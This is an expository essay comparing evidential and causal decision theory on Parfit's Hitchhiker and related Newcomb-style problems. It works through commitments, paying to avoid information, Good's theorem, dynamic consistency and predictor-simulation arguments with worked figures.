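Greene suggests a way to test such recommendations by experiment. The experimenter would record the average return from each choice, controlling only for facts that the choice gives no evidence about. When the box is opaque, the choice is evidence of the prediction, so the experimenter doesn't control for the prediction, and those who take one box end up richer. When the agent can see that the box is full, her choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so the experimenter should compare only people who have seen a full box. Among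 them, those who take both boxes end up $1,000 ahead. For the hitchhiker, this means comparing the 990 payers in town with the 10 refusers and leaving out the travellers still in the desert.

### Where the comparison is imperfect

Although the sums agree, people respond to the two stories differently. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most common view of the transparent Newcomb problem is that the agent should take both boxes, while many people feel that the traveller should pay. They suggest that the difference may come from framing, since one story makes people vividly picture money in a box and the other makes them picture dying in the desert. The transparent Newcomb problem also lacks the hitchhiker story's moral overtones, since the agent has promised nothing and few people would feel that she owes the predictor $1,000.

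The traveller, by stipulation, doesn't care about promises or gratitude, but readers may find it hard to set their own feelings aside. Taking the driver out of the story could help. In this version, the traveller rides an unattended cable car with a lie detector on the door and a slot at the other end where passengers are supposed to drop $1,000 that nobody will ever collect. The values are the same as before. Anyone who still thinks she should pay can't be relying on what she owes to a rescuer.

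The driver also has a motive that anyone can understand, as *Parfit's Hitchhiker* observes. The driver makes money only by carrying people who pay, whereas a predictor who hands out millions in boxes has no obvious purpose. This makes the hitchhiker's case easier to take seriously as a real possibility, though EDT's calculation uses only the driver's reliability.

A more important difference is that the driver predicts by reading what the traveller knows about herself, while the predictor has to forecast her choice by whatever means necessary. Arbital describes an agent who has until the end of the day to choose and decides to take only box B if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, closes higher. To predict her choice, the predictor must predict the stock market. If she then sees that the box is full, she has a valuable tip that the market will rise, and can buy options that pay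 out if it does.

A hitchhiker couldn't get a tip like this from the driver. If she planned to pay only if the market rose, she could truthfully say in the desert that she didn't know whether she would pay, and the driver could learn nothing about share prices from her face. The driver's 99% accuracy therefore makes sense only for travellers who know what they would do. The equivalence with the transparent Newcomb problem holds for these travellers, including the one in the standard case, who can foresee what she will do.

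Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust, and they argue on other grounds for paying the driver and taking one box. The equivalence alone does not favour those answers, because someone confident that taking both full boxes is right can use it just as well to argue that the traveller should keep her $1,000.

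## Binding oneself and avoiding information before the ride

While still in the desert, a traveller who follows EDT can work out that once she reaches the cash machine in town, paying will be worth $1,000 less to her than refusing, so she will refuse. Because she foresees this, she cannot honestly promise to pay. If the driver asks whether she will, she can lie and say yes, but she has a 1% chance of getting away with it. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of a traveller who follows CDT.

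In the desert, the hitchhiker would be delighted to learn that she was going to pay, because this would be evidence that the driver would rescue her. But EDT ranks only the actions available to an agent when she chooses, and she can't pay yet. She can promise, plead, say nothing or tell the driver the truth. By the time she can pay, she already knows that she has been rescued, so paying no longer gives her evidence of it.

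Two kinds of action would help the hitchhiker, but the standard story rules out both. She could make it certain now that she will pay later, or arrange to decide about the payment before finding out whether she has been rescued.

### What a binding commitment is worth

Suppose the traveller has a phone signal in the desert and can make a binding commitment by giving her bank an irrevocable order to pay the driver $1,000 when she reaches town. She can then truthfully say that the driver will get the money, but the driver can still judge her only by her face, and reads it correctly 99% of the time. The order turns a traveller who would refuse into one who will pay. Giving it is therefore worth −$10,990 to her, the same as the news that she is a payer, and not giving it is worth −$990,000, the same as the news that she is a refuser.

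She should therefore be willing to pay the bank any fee up to the difference, $979,010, even if she owes the fee whether or not she gets the ride.

The order is worth less to someone who might have paid anyway. If q is her probability that she would pay without it, its value is:

(1 − q) × $979,010

At even odds, that is $489,505. A follower of EDT who has worked out what she will do in town has a q close to zero, so she would give nearly the full amount to bind herself.

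She could also bind herself with a contract that fines her $1,001 if she reaches town and doesn't pay. In town, paying is then worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,001, so she pays. The bank order makes her preferences in town irrelevant, while the fine changes them. With either arrangement, she can honestly tell the driver that she will pay.

A commitment has to come early enough. If someone offers her the bank order when the car is already entering town, accepting it would lose her $1,000, so she turns it down.

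CDT also recommends giving the order in the desert, because it causes her to answer honestly, which causes the driver to take her. But suppose the driver decided yesterday, using a detailed file on her that predicts with 99% accuracy whether she will end up paying, taking into account any commitments she makes, and she doesn't know what he decided. CDT now recommends that she refuse to give the order, since it can't change his decision and will cost her $1,000 if he is coming. EDT still recommends giving it, because the driver has nearly always decided to rescue people who do.

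### The Binding Principle

If the traveller dies only because she can't bind herself, perhaps her circumstances are at fault and not EDT. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) examines a general version of this defence, which he calls the Binding Principle. It holds that when a decision theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. Meacham finds the idea in a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne.

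In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. No single piece changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so whatever she does about the others, she is better off taking it. She takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

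Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this is not the fault of standard decision theory. One could defend EDT in the desert the same way. Meacham similarly argues that, in the transparent Newcomb problem, a follower of EDT who can bind herself will commit to taking only one box before she sees what the boxes contain, and will probably become rich.

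But Meacham rejects the principle. A problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem, because it gives her more options. The traveller would be fine if she could bind herself, but the theory still leads her to disaster when she can't. Meacham compares the principle to a defence of CDT that excuses its bad results because they arise only for agents who can't choose at random. Meacham replies that being able to choose at random is useful, but so is being omniscient, and we don't ignore a theory's bad results for people who aren't omniscient.

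He accepts the weaker principle that it is unfair to blame one decision rule for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding. This doesn't protect EDT, because under a rule of acting as one would have wanted to bind oneself to act, the traveller would pay without any commitment.

Even if the Binding Principle were correct, it would only excuse the theory and would not help a traveller who cannot bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares add that commitments take foresight and planning and can require a lot of resources. Someone who first hears the rules of the transparent Newcomb problem while looking at a full box has had no chance to commit to anything.

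Meacham also uses a test that Brian Skyrms proposed in 1982. A decision rule recommends itself if, by its own standards, the behaviour it produces is among the best available. No rule can be expected to pass in every case, because someone who expects to forget what she knows, change her values or stop following the rule may have good reason to want her later choices made differently. The traveller, however, will update correctly, keep the same preferences and follow EDT throughout. Yet in the desert, EDT assigns −$990,000 to following EDT and −$10,990 to following some other rule that would have her pay. If she can bind herself, the difference disappears, because a follower of EDT then pays as well.

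### Deciding before the blindfold comes off

The second remedy leaves her free to refuse. After the driver has read her face, he gives her a blindfold and earplugs and seats her on a bench. The bench shakes for an hour, whether it is on his truck or still on the sand. Someone then asks her, by tapping on her hand, whether she authorises a payment of $1,000. The blindfold comes off only after she has answered. Her answer takes effect if she is in town, and nothing happens if she is still in the desert. The driver takes her if and only if he reads her as someone who would authorise the payment.

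When she answers, she has no evidence of where she is, so the figures from the desert still apply. Under EDT, authorising the payment is worth −$10,990 and refusing is worth −$990,000, so she authorises it. She can foresee this when the driver questions her, so she can honestly say that she will pay, and she gets the ride 99 times in 100.

A follower of CDT would refuse to authorise the payment. She reasons that she is already either in town or in the desert, and that authorising can't move her but will cost her $1,000 if she is in town. The driver predicts this and leaves her in the desert. So the blindfold saves only the follower of EDT, whereas a binding commitment made before the driver reads her face saves followers of either theory.

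| Expected result | Follows EDT | Follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard case | −$990,000 | −$990,000 |
| Binding commitment | −$10,990 | −$10,990 |
| Blindfold | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |

In the desert, a follower of EDT would therefore pay as much for the blindfold as for the bank order. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she would also pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem, to avoid seeing whether box B is full.

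The blindfold works even if she could easily push it up and look before answering. If she looked and found herself in town, she would refuse to pay, so the driver would probably have read her as someone who would refuse. Learning that she is going to peek would therefore make her 99% confident that she is still in the desert. Peeking has an expected value of −$990,000, compared with −$10,990 for keeping the blindfold on, so she keeps it on. In the standard case she has no such choice, because she can't help noticing that she has arrived.

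### Paying a dollar not to know

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a similar case, which they call Optional Newcomb. An agent faces the usual two boxes. Before she chooses, the experimenters tell her they will reveal what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. The predictor is very good at predicting both whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. It has filled the opaque box only if it predicted that she would end up taking that box alone.

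If she doesn't pay, she will see what is in the box, and EDT will then recommend taking both boxes whether it is full or empty. If she pays, she won't know what is in the box, and EDT will recommend taking only that one. With the usual sums and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, paying to stay ignorant has an expected value of $989,999, which is the usual $990,000 for taking one box minus the dollar she pays. Seeing the contents for free has an expected value of only $11,000.

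So she pays the dollar, and would still pay if the experimenters charged nearly $979,000. A follower of CDT would keep the dollar, because she will take both boxes whether or not she sees inside.

In Optional Newcomb, the agent avoids the information because she expects it to change what she does, and that change is strong evidence that the box is empty. Shredding a newspaper to avoid bad news is different, because reading it wouldn't lead to a worse decision.

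Isaacs and Levinstein think the case may be a problem for EDT, but they don't regard it as their strongest objection. Paying the dollar stops the agent from later making a choice she already considers a mistake. She would rather keep the dollar and commit her later self to taking one box, but she can't. They think paying to avoid information would be worse if no later decision depended on that information.

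### Good's theorem

Paying to avoid free information conflicts with a well-known theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow (2017) describe the theorem as the claim that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before she chooses. An observation is free if making it loses her no money, time or opportunities.

One of their examples is a $1 bet at even odds on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose the bettor thinks the horse has a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing to her. A tipster offers a free forecast, which she thinks is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. She would be 70% confident of a win after a favourable forecast and 30% confident after an unfavourable one. If she listens, she will bet only when the forecast is favourable, and the bet will then be worth (0.7 × $1) − (0.3 × $1) = $0.40.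 She expects a favourable forecast half the time, so listening is worth $0.20.

The general argument compares two quantities. E stands for what she might observe, and U(a, E) for the expected utility of action a once she has observed E.

- Looking first: Σ over E of P(E) × [the highest U(a, E) of any action]
- Choosing now: the highest value, for any single action a, of Σ over E of P(E) × U(a, E)

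If she looks before choosing, she can pick the best action for each observation instead of using the same action for all of them. She could still take whatever action she would have chosen without looking, so she can't do worse by looking first.

This argument uses the same probabilities, P(E), in both lines, but for a follower of EDT in Optional Newcomb they differ. If she takes one box without looking, the probability that it is full is 0.99. If the probability were still 0.99 when she looked, looking would be worth (0.99 × $1,001,000) + (0.01 × $1,000) = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than taking one box without looking, and Good's theorem would hold. But she knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes, so the probability that she sees a full box is only 0.01, and looking is worth $11,000.

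The blindfolded traveller is in the same position. If she had a 99% chance of being in town whether or not she could see, seeing would save her the payment 99% of the time, which is worth $990 on average. But a traveller who can see will refuse to pay, so her chance of being in town is only 1%.

Good's argument therefore fails here because it assumes that the probabilities of the states she might observe don't depend on what she does. Ahmed and Salow mention one condition of this kind, that the observation must not affect any event on which the success of her actions depends. Looking into a box meets this condition if "affect" means "cause", since looking doesn't move the money. But EDT uses conditional probabilities as weights, so Good's argument also requires that neither looking nor the choice it leads to is evidence about what there is to see. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog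 post that calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false", points out that Good's proof assumes a decision theory in the style of Leonard Savage, in which each state of the world has the same probability whatever the agent does.

### Whether avoiding information is irrational

Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a follower of EDT can expect to be worse off for learning more. They argue that information is a tool, and that an agent who expects it to be misleading can disregard it. They cite papers by Skyrms (1982) and Arntzenius (2008) as earlier discussions of the problem.

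Meacham describes an example from Arntzenius in which the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before each game, you have to bet on one of the teams. A winning bet on the Yankees earns $1 and a losing one costs $2, while a winning bet on the Red Sox earns $2 and a losing one costs $1. With no other information, you should bet on the Yankees every time, and you can expect to be $7 ahead after ten games.

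Now suppose that before you place each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you are going to win it.

| | Told that you will win | Told that you will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

Whatever the predictor tells you, EDT now recommends betting on the Red Sox. You can expect to win one bet and lose nine, for a net loss of $7. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, because he has told her nothing about the causes of the result, and expects to finish $7 ahead. Before the series begins, a follower of EDT would pay up to $14 to keep the predictor quiet.

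This happens for the same reason that the traveller refuses to pay in town. If you bet on the Yankees, you have a 90% chance of hearing that you will win, compared with only 10% if you bet on the Red Sox. Once you have heard the message, your bet can no longer improve your chance of hearing good news, so the only remaining difference is the extra dollar for betting on the Red Sox.

One objection in Ahmed and Huw Price's 2012 reply to Arntzenius is that he averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. If you have heard that you will win, the relevant comparison is presumably with other people who have heard this, and among them, those who bet on the Red Sox earn $2 while those who bet on the Yankees earn $1. This is a good defence of the bet you make after hearing the message, but it doesn't explain why a rational agent would pay to avoid hearing it. Before the predictor speaks,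 the relevant population includes everyone, and EDT itself favours betting on the Yankees.

Another possible reply is that it isn't always irrational to avoid free information. Ahmed and Salow argue for this on grounds unrelated to EDT. One of their examples is an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance, you can tell where it is pointing only to within one position. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd, or the same for one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, you think odd and even are equally likely, so you buy neither bet.

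If you look and the hand is pointing at 53, you can tell only that the number is 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you become 67% confident that the number is even, buy that bet and lose 60 cents. The same thing happens at every position, because the two neighbouring numbers are even whenever the true one is odd, and vice versa. You know this in advance, so you should not look.

Good's argument fails here because it assumes that the possible observations don't overlap. If the hand were at 52, you would learn that the number was 51, 52 or 53, which is compatible with what you learn when it is at 53. Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample involves people who dislike risk in a way that expected utility theory doesn't allow. Neither counterexample applies to the traveller, who maximises expected utility and can tell exactly whether she is in town. They show only that avoiding free information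 doesn't by itself prove that an agent is irrational.

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with a weaker principle, that a rational agent will make her action depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so without giving anything up. She doesn't need to learn the answer, since a machine could act for her, and she may tell it to do the same thing whatever the answer is.

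EDT satisfies this principle even where it violates Good's theorem. Suppose an agent can program a machine to choose for her in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the machine would leave box A behind if box B were full. She should program the machine to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. These instructions are worth $990,010, which is $10 more than always taking only box B. Looking in box B and choosing for herself is worth only $11,000, because after looking she won't follow the instructions she would have given the machine.

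### Plans that stop looking best

The traveller's problem can also be described in terms of plans. In the desert, "pay if I reach town" is the best plan by her standards, but she abandons it when it is time to pay. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, call an agent dynamically consistent if the best plan at the start remains among the best at each later point that it could lead her to. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* similarly defines dynamic consistency as a match between the plans an agent could rationally choose in advance and those she could rationally carry out step by step.

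Rothfus writes in *The Logic of Planning* that work on this subject has mostly used theories like Savage's, which sharply separate acts from states, and has largely neglected Jeffrey's. In Jeffrey's framework, a plan must be a proposition to have a news value. The simplest approach treats a plan as a set of "if I observe this, I do that" statements, each of which is true whenever its "if" part is false. Learning that such a plan is true means learning that one of its possible endings will happen. Rothfus showed in 2020 that an agent who ranks plans this way can be dynamically inconsistent.

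To see how, suppose an agent is about to observe something good or something bad, and has two plans.

| | After the bad observation | After the good observation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 11 |

Plan 2 is better by 1 whatever she observes. But suppose that learning she will follow Plan 1 makes the good observation 90% likely, while learning she will follow Plan 2 makes it 10% likely. Before she observes anything, Plan 1 has an expected value of (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 10) = 9, and Plan 2 has an expected value of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 11) = 2. She therefore prefers Plan 1 at first, but switches to Plan 2 as soon as she has observed anything. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, paying corresponds to Plan 1, and arriving in town corresponds to the good observation.

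This can't happen in two large classes of problems. In the first, the agent makes a sequence of choices and learns nothing between them except what she herself has done. A plan is then just a list of actions, and carrying out the first action only rules out the lists that begin differently. If there were a better way to continue, adding it to the first action would have made a better plan from the start. In the second class, the agent does make observations, but learning which plan she will follow doesn't change the probability of any of them. The same probabilities then apply to every plan, so the best plan contains the best action for each observation she might make. The traveller's problem is in neither class, because she learns on the way whether she has been rescued, and what she plans to do is strong evidence about whether she will be.

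Huttegger and Rothfus offer defenders of Jeffrey's theory another way to interpret plans. They read a plan such as "if I reach town, I will pay" as an indicative conditional, a supposition about what is in fact the case, and find that this brings the theory much closer to dynamic consistency.

However, it may not help the traveller. On a widely held view, the probability of such a conditional is the probability that she pays given that she reaches town, so the conditional is no evidence about whether she reaches town. If she starts out thinking she has a 50% chance of getting there, that chance is the same under either plan. Planning to pay is then worth −$500,500 and planning to refuse −$500,000. She prefers refusing from the beginning and never changes her mind, but the driver, who can tell what she would do, still leaves her behind.

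Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires dynamic consistency. Huttegger and Rothfus argue that an agent who expects to abandon her best plan may pay to commit herself to it, and so end up worse off than if her evaluations had been stable. The traveller's willingness to pay for the bank order is an example. Others, including Brian Hedden, think the standards of rationality apply to a person at each moment, not to her life as a whole. On this view, the traveller may choose rationally both in the desert and in town, even though the second choice undermines the first.

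A traveller who follows CDT has the same problem, since she wishes in the desert that she would pay and then refuses in town. According to Wolfgang Schwarz, an attractive form of CDT is dynamically inconsistent even in some problems where the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between her choices.

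## Conditions under which an evidential agent pays

Under EDT, a traveller who decides while blindfolded pays because she has no evidence of where she is. If she can see that she is at the cash machine, she refuses because she is certain that she has arrived. Most real evidence falls between no evidence and certainty. Whether she pays also depends on how the driver makes his predictions, whether he can be wrong, and what she expects of herself. Some changes to these conditions lead her to pay in town, though not always for a good reason.

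### Doubt about having arrived

In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the evidential traveller reasons from seeing that she is in town. But people dying of thirst sometimes hallucinate. Suppose a few of the travellers stuck in the desert have a hallucination so complete that it includes the ride, the town and the cash machine, and that this experience is L times as likely in town as in the desert. If everyone who reaches town has it, so does one in every L travellers still in the desert. Paying an imaginary driver costs no money and doesn't get anyone rescued.

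The illustration also needs a traveller who doesn't know her own disposition and starts out thinking that she is equally likely to pay or refuse. The driver can't learn her disposition from what she knows about herself, so he must have other evidence, such as a file on her past behaviour. He is still right 99% of the time. (If she could already tell from her own inclinations that she was going to refuse, refusing would give her no further news, and she would keep her money.)

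Suppose that L is 10,000 and that the driver meets two million travellers, half of whom would pay.

| | In town | In the desert, but seeing a town |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 who would pay | 990,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 who would refuse | 10,000 | 99 |

All these people have the same experience. Of the payers who have it, only one in 990,001 is still in the desert. Of the refusers, 99 in 10,099 are, or about 1%. In general, the probabilities that she is in town, given what she sees and what she does, are:

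- If she pays: 99L / (99L + 1)
- If she refuses: L / (L + 99)

Refusing is now slightly worse news about where she is, and she has to weigh this against the $1,000 she would keep. Compared with dying, being rescued and paying is worth $999,000, and being rescued and refusing is worth $1,000,000. So under EDT she should pay when the probability that she has been rescued, given that she refuses, is less than 0.999 times the probability given that she pays. This is true whenever L is below about 98,900.

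| L | Value of paying | Value of refusing | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the blindfold) | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | Paying |
| 10,000 | −$1,001 | −$9,803 | Paying |
| 1,000,000 | −$1,000 | −$99 | Refusing |
| No hallucinations | −$1,000 | $0 | Refusing |

When L is 10,000, the traveller should pay even though, before considering what to do, she is 99.99% confident that she is in town. Learning that she refuses to pay would raise the probability that she is still in the desert from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, and a one-in-100 chance of dying is far worse for her than losing $1,000. She should keep her money only if she would still be at least 99.9% confident of having arrived after learning that she refuses.

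A similar threshold applies to Optional Newcomb. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, the agent who pays to stay ignorant takes only the opaque box, but she has not seen what is inside. Someone with very good but imperfect evidence about its contents should still take both boxes, just as the traveller should refuse to pay when L is 1,000,000.

A traveller with L at 10,000 would also rather not improve her evidence, for the same reason that the blindfolded traveller doesn't peek. If she pinched herself, questioned passers-by and became certain that the town was real, she would refuse to pay. So if she learned that she was going to make these checks, she would conclude that she was a refuser, with an expected value of −$9,803, whereas paying without checking is worth −$1,001.

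None of this gives an ordinary traveller who arrives in good health a reason to pay. Presumably, fewer than one in 98,900 people left in the desert would hallucinate an entire journey and a working cash machine, so she should still refuse.

### A driver who runs a model of the traveller

A driver could create the same kind of doubt deliberately. Suppose he predicts what the traveller will do by running an exact computer model of her. He gives the model the experience of arriving in town, and drives the real traveller there only if the model pays. The model reasons exactly as she does, so they would make the same choice given the same experience.

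Suppose the driver predicts the traveller's choice by running a model of her, and the model also seems to see a cash machine in town. If she would pay, the model faces the choice first, and the real traveller faces it after the ride. If she would refuse, only the model faces it, because the driver sees the model refuse and leaves the traveller in the desert. An agent who sees the town and refuses must therefore be the model, so an agent following EDT treats refusing as evidence that the driver will abandon the real traveller. If she cares about that, refusing is worth −$1,000,000 and paying is worth −$1,000, so she pays.

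The traveller must give some probability to being the model. Under EDT, any probability above zero is enough if the model is exact, because learning that she refuses would make her certain that she was the model. The model also mustn't be able to tell that it is a model. In *Can you control the past*, Carlsmith makes this point about a simulated player in Newcomb's problem. If the simulated player saw a notice saying he was simulated, he could take one box, and the real player could then take both. Likewise, a model that recognised itself as a model could pay at no cost, and the traveller could ride to town and keep her money.

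She must also care about the real traveller even if she is only the model. Carlsmith discusses the corresponding assumption in Newcomb's problem while criticising a defence of CDT, which says that a causal agent who might be the simulation should take one box because her choice might cause the predictor to fill it. In his example, the player thinks he is equally likely to be simulated or real, cares only about the real player's winnings, and is 99% sure that both versions of him will take one box. Under CDT, taking one box is then worth $995,005 and taking both is worth $495,505.

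The same argument would lead a causal traveller to pay. Suppose she assigns probability c to being the model. Paying then has probability c of causing a rescue worth about a thousand times the payment, so she should pay if c is more than about one in a thousand.

Carlsmith objects that this works only for agents who care about their copies. Suppose the simulated player cares only about himself and knows that the predictor will switch him off whatever he does. If he is simulated, he has no reason to prefer either option, and if he is real, CDT recommends taking both boxes. If he is 99% sure that both versions of him will take both boxes, taking one box is worth $5,000 and taking both is worth $5,500. It doesn't help to reply that he ought to care about the real player, because decision theorists don't generally criticise people for what they want.

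Selfishness has a different effect under EDT. Suppose that being the model is worth v to the traveller whatever she does. If she refuses, she learns that she is the model, so refusing is worth v. If she pays, she may be the model, but she may also be real and $1,000 poorer. Paying is better news when being the model is worse for her than losing $1,000. A selfish traveller who dreads being switched off will pay, because paying is evidence that she is real. If she doesn't mind being the model (v = 0), she will refuse.

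Carlsmith also objects that a predictor need not simulate the person it predicts. It might use the player's genes, or study many similar people. The driver in the standard story only has to read the traveller's face, which doesn't require simulating her at a cash machine, so the traveller in town has no reason to think that she might be a simulation.

An agent who has a copy may still know which one she is. Carlsmith imagines two nearly identical agents, one in a red hat and one in a blue hat, whose choices still match. He thinks they should cooperate because their choices match, even though each knows which one she is. Suppose the driver's model of the traveller saw a red cash machine and the real traveller saw a blue one. The model might predict her almost as well, but she would know that she was real, and EDT would again recommend refusing so long as the prediction could be wrong.

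Carlsmith also doubts that uncertainty about being simulated explains why he wants to take one box. He is persuaded by imagining practice games with toy money, and he doesn't wonder whether he is simulated when he imagines them. People who think the traveller should pay probably have some reason other than the chance that she is a computer model. If that chance were their reason, they would have to change their minds on learning that the driver merely reads faces.

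### A driver who never makes mistakes

Suppose the driver is infallible and the traveller is certain of it. While she is still in the desert, the news that she would pay is worth −$1,000, and the news that she would refuse is worth −$1,000,000.

Infallibility causes no difficulty in the ordinary Newcomb problem either. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) shows that when the predictor is always right, EDT values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000. Both options have a value because the agent hasn't seen inside the opaque box, so she can still give some probability to each choice.

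An infallible driver only brings travellers who will pay into town, so once the traveller is sure that she has arrived, she is sure that she will pay. Refusing then has probability zero, and she can't calculate its expected value without dividing by zero. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT, she ignores the option of refusing and pays, because paying is the only action left.

If the driver makes any mistakes at all, she refuses. The table gives a worked illustration with even odds on her disposition.

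| Driver's error rate | Share of arrivals who refuse | Value of paying in town | Value of refusing in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | −$1,000 | $0 |
| One in a million | One in a million | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Zero | None | −$1,000 | Undefined |

As the driver gets better at predicting, fewer refusers reach town, but each one who does still keeps her $1,000, so their average result stays at $0. The recommendation changes to paying only when the error rate is exactly zero, because then no refusers reach town and there is no average to calculate.

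The traveller pays an infallible driver because she has no alternative to compare paying with, not because paying is better news than refusing. She would pay even if the agreed price were $2,000,000, which is twice as bad for her as dying in the desert.

An online post, *decision theory with f ed up reference classes*, discusses a driver who always recognises an honest promise but gives 1% of travellers a ride whether or not they would pay. It argues that committing to pay has no drawback when the driver is perfect, since refusing never gets anyone a free ride, but that with even a slightly imperfect driver, the commitment means giving up the chance of one.

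The post also considers what to do when an option would leave nobody in the traveller's position. Giving that option an average of zero would make refusing look better than paying, and she would die in the desert. Ruling the option out makes her pay, but causes problems in other cases, such as when an infallible blackmailer threatens only people who will give in. Anyone who receives a threat would have to rule out refusing, even though refusing would have prevented the threat.

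For the imperfect driver, the post tentatively concludes that there is no best decision, because the traveller's choice changes which people she should average over. If she refuses, she belongs to the 1% who would have had the ride anyway, so she has no reason to regret refusing. If she pays, she thinks there is only a 1% chance that she would have had the ride as a refuser, so she has little reason to regret paying. EDT still recommends refusing, because it compares refusers in town with payers in town, and the refusers are richer. The difficulty the post raises is a reason to question that comparison, but it is not a gap in the theory like the one an infallible driver creates.

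In practice, nobody should be certain that a driver is infallible. An agent who is 99.9999% confident of it still gives some probability to refusing in town, and would take her refusal as proof that he makes mistakes. She therefore values refusing at $0 and keeps her money.

The jump also depends on her being completely certain that she has arrived. In the first worked illustration, suppose L stays fixed while the driver becomes more accurate. If she sees a town and refuses to pay, either the driver made a mistake or she is hallucinating, and hallucination becomes more likely as his accuracy rises. She should pay once his accuracy exceeds about 99.9% if L is 1,000,000, or about 99.9999% if L is a billion.

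If she has any such doubt, refusing has a value even when the driver is infallible. Refusing would then mean that she was certainly still in the desert, so it is worth −$1,000,000. The value of refusing therefore falls steadily as the driver improves, with no sudden jump, and at some point drops below −$1,000.

### What the traveller expects of herself

An agent can also be certain of what she will do without an infallible driver. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn's *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977) with the point that, under EDT, extreme expectations about oneself can lead to any action. In their example, an agent who can take either $1 or $100 is already certain that she will take the $1. She therefore can't evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1, which confirms her expectation.

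The same thing could save the hitchhiker. If a traveller were somehow certain that she would pay, she could not evaluate refusing once she reached town, so she would pay. Her promise in the desert would be honest, and she would get the ride 99 times in 100. A traveller with the same preferences who was certain that she would refuse would usually die. EDT gives neither traveller a reason to change her expectation.

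In his own paper, Spohn proposes that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts being considered, a general principle that would avoid this trouble. He argues that such probabilities are irrelevant to the choice, since an agent chooses whichever act she likes best, however probable it is. Her bets can't reveal them either. Her willingness to bet on rain shows how likely she thinks rain is, but if someone offers her a bet that she will perform some act, she can perform it and collect. Whether she accepts therefore depends on whether the winnings make the act worthwhile.

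People do say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn thinks such remarks are really about circumstances, and that this speaker means he doesn't expect unusually warm weather, a change in fashion or an offer of 1,000 Deutschmarks to wear them. Spohn adds that people say such things only about acts they don't yet have to decide on.

His principle also rules out unconditional probabilities for anything that depends on the act, because one could use them to work out the probability of the act itself. If the traveller thinks she has a 70% chance of being rescued, for example, then the driver's accuracy implies that she is about 70.4% likely to pay:

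P(pay) = [P(rescue) − P(rescue | refuse)] / [P(rescue | pay) − P(rescue | refuse)] = (0.70 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01)

Spohn therefore rejects Jeffrey's framework, in which acts have probabilities. He prefers Peter Fishburn's model, in which the agent has a separate set of probabilities for the consequences of each act. The model does not define these probabilities as ratios, so she can evaluate taking the $100 even if she is never going to take it.

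This wouldn't settle the case of the infallible driver, however. In the desert, the traveller gave herself no chance of reaching town if she refused to pay, so updating those probabilities on having arrived would again require dividing by zero. She would need to adopt new probabilities on arrival.

It also matters whether the principle covers acts the agent can perform now or acts she will be able to perform only later. Ledwig (2005) argues for the first interpretation in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*. On that reading, the traveller may have a probability for paying while she is in the desert, where she can't yet pay, but not at the cash machine. When the driver questions her, she could then predict whether she will pay without the prediction limiting her options later.

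### The cosmic ray problem

The usual defence of EDT is that nobody is completely certain what she will do. At the very least, a cosmic ray might hit her brain and make her take the $100. Soares and Fallenstein find this defence unsatisfactory in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They point out that in a deterministic world, an accurate enough description gives probability zero to every act the agent won't perform. Adding artificial uncertainty lets her calculate a value for those acts, but the value may be misleading. If only a cosmic ray would make her take the best action, taking it is a sign that something has gone wrong with her.

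Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into the cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If she learns that this has happened, she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up.

Suppose she almost always takes the $1 and knows it. If she takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly hit her, and she will end up $900 poorer. Taking the $1 leaves her $1 richer, so EDT recommends it. Her fear is also justified, because following this advice ensures that she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her. If a follower of CDT were told the same about herself, she would ignore the warning, take the $100 and prove it wrong.

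An agent who instead expects to take the $100 almost every time does well. For her, taking the $1 would be evidence of a cosmic ray and would cost her $999 overall, so she takes the $100. Both expectations are self-confirming, and EDT doesn't favour one over the other.

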